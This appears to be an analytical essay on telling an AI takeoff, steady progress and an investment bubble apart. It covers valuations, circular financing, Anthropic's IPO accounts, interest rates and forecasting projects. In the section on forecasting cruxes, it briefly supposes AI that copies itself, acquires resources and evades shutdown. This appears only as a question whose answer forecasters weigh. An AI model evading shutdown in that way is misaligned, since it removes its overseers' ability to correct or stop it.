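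Options could help distinguish the two beliefs. An option to buy all of OpenAI for $5 trillion at a later date would be worth 10 percent of $9 trillion, or $900 billion, to the first investor, but nothing to the second, who believes OpenAI will never be worth more than $2.8 trillion. Options on a listed company's shares work the same way, so the prices of options with different strike prices show roughly how much weight traders give to extreme gains. But few people trade options that pay out only after a huge rise, and most options expire within two or three years, which may be too soon for a takeoff.

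The terms a company fails to get are also informative. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion or more, but cut its target as AI shares fell sharply. El Destape's *El gigante detrás de ChatGPT cerró un acuerdo multimillonario* reports that OpenAI received about $11 billion at the first closing and that the total could reach $20 billion. The round valued OpenAI 47 percent above its last valuation but 11 percent below the one it had asked for. A growing gap between what AI companies seek and what they get would be evidence that investors were losing confidence, although companies may also open negotiations with an unrealistic price.

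Anthropic's valuation moved even more. Investors in a private round in May valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), some investors were discussing $2 trillion by early October but cut that to about $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances. Less than a week after trading began, the stock fell to $73.85, below the IPO price, then rose 65 percent in eight days. The long-run prospects of AI can hardly have improved that much in that time, so much of the movement was probably noise. Much of a 47 percent rise over eight months could be noise too.

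### Circular financing

Some of the largest investors in AI developers are also their suppliers. In circular financing, a chip or cloud company invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the investor's products.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The developer announces a $10 billion funding round, and the chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue. If the developer instead rents the chips from a cloud company, the cloud company buys them, which adds to its capital expenditure, and can cite the developer's contract as proof of demand. A single deal can therefore raise funding, revenue and capital expenditure before anyone outside these companies has paid for an AI product.

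The chip maker may also accept a valuation that an ordinary investor would refuse. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it makes a $7 billion profit on the sale, so it breaks even if its stake is worth at least $3 billion. A price set by a supplier is therefore weaker evidence of the developer's value than the same price set by a pension fund.

Nvidia has invested about $30 billion in OpenAI. Six companies (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC) bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its IPO. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price.

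A supplier's investment in AI developers that buy its products would make sense in a takeoff, under steady progress or in a bubble. A supplier that expected a takeoff would want shares in its customers. Under steady progress, it might finance a customer with good prospects but little cash. In a bubble, such deals keep the supplier's sales growing after real demand has weakened. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much of a developer's spending is covered by revenue from its own customers.

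Anthropic's revenue covers most of its spending. In the first nine months of 2026, the company took in $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so on balance it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money.

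OpenAI depends much more on investors. In the third quarter it had about $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It therefore spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue, not counting $2.6 billion in stock-based pay. The two companies' valuations, $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion, do not show this difference.

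Customers can also be spending investors' money, for instance if they are AI start-ups. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

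### Anthropic's accounts

In a private round, a company can largely choose which figures to show and who sees them. Before it sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that follows Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Independent auditors check the annual accounts, and investors can sue over false statements. SEC staff can ask for missing information, but the agency does not vouch for the figures, as the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states.

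The rules led Anthropic to publish facts it had not yet disclosed. The first public version of its S-1, on 26 October, left the third-quarter revenue and the table of contractual obligations blank. The table had also been blank in the initial confidential filing and five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The June accounts would become too old to use on 13 November, so Anthropic had to add third-quarter results to go public after that date. It published both the results and the obligations a week after the first public version.

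These newest figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but they are still far more informative than a valuation. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter and total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, though whether Anthropic made money depends on the measure. Computing and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of the expenses, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

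| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | $2.5 billion profit | Leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations |
| Operating income | $0.6 billion loss | Includes both |
| Net income | $23.3 billion loss | Also includes changes in the value of convertible notes |

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If the loan is $1 billion and the shares are now worth $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Anthropic recorded $94.3 billion of such losses on its notes and similar instruments in nine months, mainly because its valuation had risen. They made up most of its $104 billion net loss for that period, so the net loss came largely from the rise in its valuation rather than from a failing business.

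The operating loss is more useful. Anthropic blamed it mainly on the donation charge and on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Renting at short notice fits a company with more customers than it can serve. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers may get most of the benefit of better models.

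Readers can also use the accounts to work out how fast revenue must grow to justify the share price. Suppose investors who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation want a return of 10 percent a year for five years, and buyers in 2031 will pay 25 times annual profit. The company must then be worth $2.4 trillion and earn a profit of about $97 billion a year. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, revenue must grow from $68 billion a year, the third-quarter rate, to about $390 billion. This requires growth of 42 percent a year, less than Anthropic achieved in the third quarter alone. If it keeps only a tenth, revenue must grow by 70 percent a year.

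Under the first assumption, steady progress could justify the IPO price without a takeoff. Each new set of accounts tests the assumed growth and profit margin, whereas another funding round would show only that someone had paid a new price. Several years of slow growth or thin margins would be good evidence that investors in 2026 had overpaid.

Anthropic's commitments would make such a disappointment costly. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with half due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, the company would take in roughly $290 billion by then, far less than the $447.5 billion due. It could also owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

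The accounts are little help in distinguishing steady progress from takeoff, because both could produce rapid sales growth. The prospectus's list of risks is more relevant, because Anthropic said there that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets AI that improves itself as the core of the company's business plan. Companies have legal reasons to list even remote risks, and this one would also attract some investors. Still, Anthropic has committed itself to a claim that outsiders can later check, which it does not do by having a high valuation.

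### Earlier run-ups in share prices

Anthropic's share price history is too short to show what usually follows a boom. Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied that question in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), using the share prices of American industries from 1926 to 2014. The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts.

The researchers found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had risen by at least 100 percent over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40 percent or more within the next two years, which the researchers counted as a crash. The crash rate rose with the size of the run-up, from about 20 percent after a gain of 50 percent relative to the market to 53 percent after a gain of 100 percent and 80 percent after a gain of 150 percent.

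Fama was right about average returns, which were not unusually low after the run-ups. Prices in some industries kept rising, and those gains offset the crashes in others. Selling as soon as prices had doubled was not reliably profitable even when a crash followed, because prices typically rose for several more months first.

Run-ups that ended in a crash tended to have more volatile prices, more newly issued shares, a steeper rise towards the end and larger gains among younger companies than those that lasted. At least two of these warning signs were present in late 2026. SpaceX and Anthropic set successive records for the largest IPO, in June and November, and Anthropic's share price swung widely. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* puts the final amount raised in Anthropic's IPO at $93.5 billion.

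A run-up across a whole industry is therefore better evidence of a coming crash than any single funding round. But the study has only 40 cases, and some are not independent, because several technology industries boomed together in the late 1990s. It also covers only publicly traded shares. A private valuation changes when a company chooses to sell shares, so it cannot be used to tell whether prices have become more volatile or are accelerating.

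*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how a successful technology could produce a boom and a crash even if investors made no mistakes. At first, only a few companies use the technology, so its failure would barely affect most people's wealth, and diversified investors do not demand much extra return for the risk. Uncertainty can even raise share prices, because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses.

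If the technology works, the rest of the economy adopts it, and investors can no longer avoid its risks by holding other shares. They therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Suppose a company pays out all its earnings, which will be $10 billion next year and grow by 4 percent a year forever. Its value is next year's earnings divided by the required return minus the growth rate. At a required return of 8 percent, that is $10 billion ÷ 0.04, or $250 billion. At 10 percent, it is about $167 billion, a third less, even though the company's expected earnings are the same.

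Investors can see the pattern only in hindsight, because they cannot know in advance that the technology will succeed. Pástor and Veronesi compared their model with American railway shares before the Civil War and internet shares around 2000, and found that prices moved roughly as the model predicted. On their account, even a steep fall in AI shares would not prove that buyers had been foolish or that AI had disappointed.

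The warning signs in *Bubbles for Fama* fit this explanation poorly. They helped to predict returns as well as crashes, which suggests that some investors were ignoring information they already had. Both accounts could still be partly true if a real technology raised prices and careless buyers pushed them further. A crash after a run-up would be strong evidence for the bubble scenario as defined here only if later profits were also too low to justify the earlier price.

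### Interest rates and takeoff

Share prices are a poor way to look for takeoff because investors have to guess which companies will keep the gains. Interest rates avoid this problem. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that expectations of very powerful AI should raise real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation).

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. Many would prefer to borrow and spend some of their future wealth now. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates must rise until the two balance. A simple version of the theory is:

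real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × g + δ

Here ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of human extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is about 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent would raise it to 11 percent, as would an 8 percent yearly risk of extinction with growth still at 2 percent.

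To check the link, the researchers compared real interest rates with growth across countries and found that higher long-term rates tended to be followed by higher growth. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 percent when they first made the argument, so they concluded that bond investors did not expect AI to transform the economy, for good or ill, within the next few decades.

Low interest rates are evidence about what investors believe, and investors may be wrong. Someone who expects takeoff could try to profit by betting that rates will rise, but might have to wait years for other investors to agree, losing money in the meantime. The link between expected growth and interest rates is also uncertain in theory. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down even if the economy was about to grow quickly. No country in the historical data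 grew as fast as a takeoff might allow, so applying the link to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Rising interest rates would be ambiguous too. In October 2026, investors cited higher bond yields (the returns that bonds pay at their current prices) as one reason for their caution about AI shares. Some of the rise could come from expected inflation, and comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones would help to show how much. Heavy borrowing by governments or data-centre builders can also raise real rates, whether AI is in a bubble or progressing steadily. But an ordinary borrowing boom would not easily explain long-term real rates of 8 or 10 percent in a country with a government that lenders trust. Such rates would be strong evidence that investors expected either explosive growth or catastrophe, although they would not show which.

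*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured how American bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors expect a takeoff sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. The declines were large and statistically significant, and yields fell for inflation-linked and corporate bonds as well as ordinary government bonds.

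In the researchers' model, lower yields mean that investors expected less consumption growth or gave a lower probability to extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an economy with almost no scarcity. This seems to be evidence against a market belief in takeoff, but there were only a few major releases, and the bond market was also reacting to other news in the same weeks, including inflation and the Federal Reserve's plans. Investors also react only to surprises. If they had expected an even better model, an impressive release could lower yields even though their long-run expectations for AI were still higher than a year earlier.

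## Attempts to find indicators that separate the scenarios

Share prices and interest rates reflect what investors expect. People who study AI closely also disagree about its future, and several groups of them have tried to find observations that would show which side is right.

### Two days at CSET

Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 roughly match the takeoff and steady-progress scenarios. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a takeoff in 2027, after AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

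That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Authors from both sides then described what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

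They all expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought a single system might outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A new benchmark record or a failed booking would therefore not be evidence against either side.

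Timing explains part of this agreement. *AI 2027* described a scenario that its team considered plausible but faster than they really expected. Their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Someone who expects a takeoff in 2033 will expect 2027 to look much like steady progress. People who expected takeoff within a year, or who thought AI was mostly hype, would have easily found near-term disagreements. The bubble scenario had no advocate, and the essay contains no forecast about investment or share prices.

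The two sides still disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think the tests have poor construct validity, so a model could beat every human on SWE-bench without being able to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team accepts that scores exaggerate usefulness, but thinks they do so by less. They regard RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

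They also disagreed about what would follow such automation. *AI 2027* predicts that progress would accelerate dramatically. Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to limit it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

The first dispute is easier to test, because researchers can already compare a model's scores with the work it does. Kapoor has since helped run the CRUX evaluations. The second dispute is hard to settle before AI does most AI research, and by then an answer might be too late to serve as a warning.

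Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, claimed in 2026 that the two views do not diverge in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that plenty of evidence would come earlier, although it would need careful interpretation and might include no single decisive piece. Newman changed his text to say that the views do not diverge "much".

### The value of an answer

An earlier project tried to measure how much near-term evidence could change people's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were worried about AI and the other eleven were sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

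The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. By the end, the median estimate was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

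The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change someone's estimate. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, including how likely a "yes" was and how likely catastrophe would be after one. The researchers then calculated each question's value of information, the amount of uncertainty that its answer should remove on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give a compact formula:

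value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the present probability of catastrophe and q is the probability that the answer is yes. The probability of catastrophe becomes p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(x) = −x × log₂(x) − (1 − x) × log₂(1 − x)

Entropy is zero when an outcome is certain and highest when its probability is 50 percent.

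Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate rises to 28 percent, and if not, it falls to 15.7 percent. Learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty from 0.722 to an average of 0.707, or by about 2 percent. That reduction would put the question among the concerned group's best.

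Value of information takes account of how likely an event is, and a likelihood ratio does not, so an event that would be very strong evidence can still be a poor indicator. If AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. But the median sceptic gave such incidents only a 0.25 percent chance, so the question of whether they would happen had almost no value.

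The table shows how much of a participant's uncertainty some of the questions would remove. Each figure is the median for the group.

| Possible event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
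| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 0.67% | 0.01% |
| AI reaches a specified level in coding | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 0.40% | 0.03% |
| American economic growth averages 4 percent or more from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people it already trusted change their minds. That is a sensible way to use other people's judgement, but it leaves open what observation would persuade those people.

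The best question for bringing the two sides closer together was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it were no, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Between them, the two put the chance of a yes at about 22 percent, so on average the answer would close the gap by only about one point, or 5 percent.

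This result is less surprising than it looks, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can therefore expect at most a 10 percent chance of moving above 1 percent. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

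The project measured beliefs about catastrophe, not about the three scenarios. Someone certain that takeoff is coming and that it will be safe would learn nothing about catastrophe from signs of takeoff. A fall in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level had little value in the project, but it would be nearly conclusive evidence for a bubble.

Another of the project's better questions, about an event closer to takeoff, asked whether the computing power needed to match the best score on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both groups tended to treat such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself. The median forecast of it happening by 2030 was 15 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the sceptics, so they would probably learn little by waiting for it.

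Finding good questions is hard on other subjects too. Dai and colleagues had eight AI models propose questions whose answers should shift the odds on 293 prediction markets, mostly about current events. They measured how far the market price moved when each answer became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments.

### Newman's list

In early 2025, before the CSET workshop, Newman published his list of signs in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He described what he considered the slowest and fastest credible paths to AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95 percent of economic activity, then looked for differences between the two.

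On the slow path, AI improves mainly at self-contained tasks with clear right answers, which limits how much it can speed up a whole job. If AI instantly did half of a researcher's work but the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish twice as fast, and further improvement in the first half would not help. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In Newman's slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the search for new ideas. On the fast path, AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, and breakthroughs extend its skills to messy problems.

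Newman expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025, and on more or less all of them in 2026, if AI was on the fast path.

| Sign of the fast path | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves well beyond mathematics and code | Near-perfect FrontierMath score, but both AI-written research papers failed review | Partly met |
| AI finds and uses context for messy tasks | The best agent succeeded on about a fifth of real freelance jobs | Partly met |
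| AI makes fewer silly mistakes | The top agent on ShellBench succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of the tasks | Not met |
| People use agents for longer and longer tasks | Task lengths at OpenAI grew, but more slowly than METR's chart implied | Partly met |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | A quarter of American businesses used AI, up from 13 percent a year earlier | Partly met |
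| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably by the end of 2025 | Developers of the leading models rarely disclose their size | Unclear |
| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | The four largest spenders' capital expenditure rose 84 percent in a year | Met |
| At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models | No obvious public candidate; the Epoch index has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024 | Probably not met |

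By Newman's standard, these results count only moderately against the fast path, because he did not want slow adoption to count as long as AI development itself continued unhindered. He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, and doubted that outsiders would see this. METR found, using data that outsiders could not see, that AI had accelerated progress at Anthropic, which points towards the fast path.

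The one sign that came true without qualification was the growth in data-centre spending, and it is only weak evidence for the fast path. Newman's slow scenario runs to 2035 and includes a pullback in investment only as a possibility. Even if that pullback were certain, and equally likely to begin in any year from 2025 to 2035, there would be a 9 in 11 chance that it had not begun by the end of 2026. If spending were certain to keep growing on the fast path, its growth through 2026 would then favour that path by a likelihood ratio of only 11 ÷ 9, or about 1.2. A bubble, which Newman did not include as a separate path, would also produce rapid growth in spending before it burst.

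The FrontierMath score has a similar problem. Newman listed clearly superhuman scores on such tests as evidence for the fast path, but his slow path also included increasingly impressive results on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. He therefore also asked whether the gains were consistent in practice and extended beyond mathematics, science and code. Those conditions separate his two paths much better than the score does, but they are harder to check.

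### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* made numerical forecasts with dates, so its authors could check them against events. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how fast the world moved on each measure in 2025 compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

The overall pace was about 65 percent, though the figure depends on how one averages the results. Taking the mean or median across forecast categories gives 58 to 66 percent, but the individual forecasts have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of those 15 forecasts concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors preferred the category average because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

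If progress continued at 65 percent of the forecast pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and research staff, the range becomes mid-2028 to mid-2030. But both ranges assume that a takeoff will happen. One reader commented on Second Thoughts that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a massive break afterwards. The predictions graded so far concern only the first story, which is also roughly what steady progress would look like.

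Using the results as evidence requires knowing what the other two scenarios implied. Neither included comparable numbers, but the general direction of each is clear.

| Measure | *AI 2027* forecast | Result | Steady progress | Bubble before a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent | Rising scores | Rising scores |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace | Rapid growth | Rapid growth |
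| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Strong growth | Growth, but too little to justify prices |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | A rise, probably slower | A rise, possibly faster |
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Behind pace in early 2026 | A modest speed-up that levels off | No particular prediction |

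Even when two scenarios predict different numbers, the strength of the evidence depends on how accurate such predictions usually are. Suppose a forecaster who expected steady progress had predicted a SWE-bench score of 78 percent. If such forecasts have a standard error of 5 points, a result of 74.5 percent is about seven times as likely under that forecast as under the forecast of 85 percent. With a standard error of 10 points, it is only 1.6 times as likely. The grading gives only the result's distance from one forecast, which is not enough to calculate this ratio.

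Whether task lengths grew as fast as *AI 2027* forecast also depends on the comparison. METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that *AI 2027* originally published, which contained an error.

The speed-up of AI research is the measure on which the takeoff and steady-progress scenarios differ most, and it was the hardest to grade. The authors put its pace at 17 percent. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that their grading started from an old estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in April 2025, which they had since come to believe was too high. The 17 percent therefore does not mean that the speed-up grew at only 17 percent of the expected rate.

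A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scenario said that AI made research 1.20 times as fast at the start and would make it 1.50 times as fast by the time of grading, when the true figure was 1.25. Measured from 1.20, the speed-up rose by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.30, which is 17 percent of the predicted pace. If the starting figure was actually 1.00, the speed-up rose by 0.25, which is 83 percent of the predicted pace.

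The data behind these estimates are limited. METR's trial found that early-2025 tools slowed developers down, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. Doubling the amount of coding produces much less than twice as much research, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

Revenue and valuation are easier to track after the end of the grading. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would reach annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, well above the projection, but its market value in early December was still below $2.5 trillion, at about $2.2 trillion even on a fully diluted basis.

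An assessment early in 2026 put valuations at 44 percent of the forecast pace, but by May Lifland thought they were about on trend. Anyone using valuations to time a takeoff would have changed their forecast substantially and then changed it back.

Revenue ran ahead while valuations fell behind, which is mild evidence against a bubble, since a bubble tends to produce the reverse. This pattern is not evidence for takeoff, because strong sales also fit steady progress. The AI Futures Project expected that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

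### Forecasters with long and short timelines

A survey of forecasts for 2025 comes closer to a direct test, because people with different expectations predicted the same numbers. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected answers from 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed them with the survey's organisers. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

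Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. The median respondent predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified (88 percent predicted, 80.9 percent achieved) and too pessimistic about the cybersecurity test Cybench (62 percent predicted, 82 percent achieved).

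People who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to trust one group's longer-term view over the other's.

A forecaster can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that transformative AI is decades away, because the scores may have little to do with replacing workers. However, the comparison covers a narrower range of views than it seems to. The organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, and 90 percent of respondents expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2040, so few of them would have shared Kapoor and Narayanan's view that humans will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

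Revenue surprised almost everyone. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. The correct figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion.

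Such a surprise is useful evidence that customers want the product. It weakens the case for a bubble in which demand never arrives, but not for one in which sales grow quickly and still fail to justify the price. It provides little evidence for takeoff over steady progress, because even people who expected rapid takeoff generally had not predicted it.

### Milestones for changing researchers' minds

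Another approach is to ask researchers what would change their minds. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

Coding ability was the most common milestone, mentioned eight times. One professor suggested as a milestone a model that can write 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI. But coding is among the easiest kinds of work to check automatically, so rapid gains in coding would also fit Newman's slow path.

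Several researchers pointed to METR's time horizon, and one named 40 hours as an important threshold, then perhaps five doublings away. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach it in spring 2027. But of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the lowest was almost two doublings short of 40 hours and the other two were well above it, so AI may already have passed the threshold.

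Other milestones were closer to research. One researcher wanted to see AI train a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help. A PhD student asked for an AI system that could invent a new training method and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. He expected this within one or two years, so its arrival would not greatly surprise him.

A researcher at a large technology company would take runaway progress more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas, especially in fields they had not trained on. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. This milestone would therefore separate takeoff from steady progress better than more coding records would. Agents showed weak judgement in the NeurIPS experiments, which suggests that AI had not reached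 the milestone by mid-2026.

One researcher at a non-profit recommended directly measuring how much AI speeds up the work of researchers at the leading companies, and suggested a tenfold speed-up as a milestone. Direct measurement avoids inferring the speed-up from test scores, but it requires the companies' cooperation.

The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose them partly through personal contacts, and classified the answers without a second person checking them. When they asked about "red lines" for regulation, a forecasting researcher told them that the more concrete a threshold becomes, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. The same applies to milestones, since a developer can train a model to write 10,000 correct lines without making it a better researcher.

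The forecasting researcher would also see a sign of fast takeoff in companies increasingly keeping their most advanced systems for internal use. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies to do this with systems that are very good at coding or research, because releasing them could help competitors and would use up scarce computing power. If they are right, the models that outsiders can test would fall further behind the best ones as takeoff began, and public benchmark records might rise more slowly while progress inside the companies accelerated.

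## Why these indicators dominate discussion

Forecasters who looked for better indicators mostly ended up wanting data from inside the leading AI companies. Public discussion still centers on benchmark records, capital expenditure, model sizes and valuations, partly because those numbers are publicly available.

### Scheduled numbers and private ones

Listed American companies report their capital expenditure every quarter, and analysts forecast it beforehand, so a reporter can write within minutes that the figure is a record or beat expectations. A model launch usually comes with a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of competitors, and a funding announcement comes with an amount and often a valuation. Readers can compare each number with the previous one and use it to rank the companies.

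Capital expenditure is the only one of the four indicators that the law requires companies to publish regularly, and this applies only to listed companies. They don't have to disclose how much of the spending went on AI, or how much of the new computing capacity their own researchers use. Private companies don't have to publish their valuations, and no general rule requires developers to publish benchmark scores. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record parameter counts and training compute, but they have to share these records only with regulators who request them, not with the public.

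No accounting standard covers how much AI speeds up AI research, so companies that volunteer a figure choose their own definition. Anthropic has reported how much faster its technical staff think they code, while OpenAI has released the length of the tasks that AI completes in OpenAI's own work. The two figures can't be converted into each other, and neither shows how much sooner a research project finishes.

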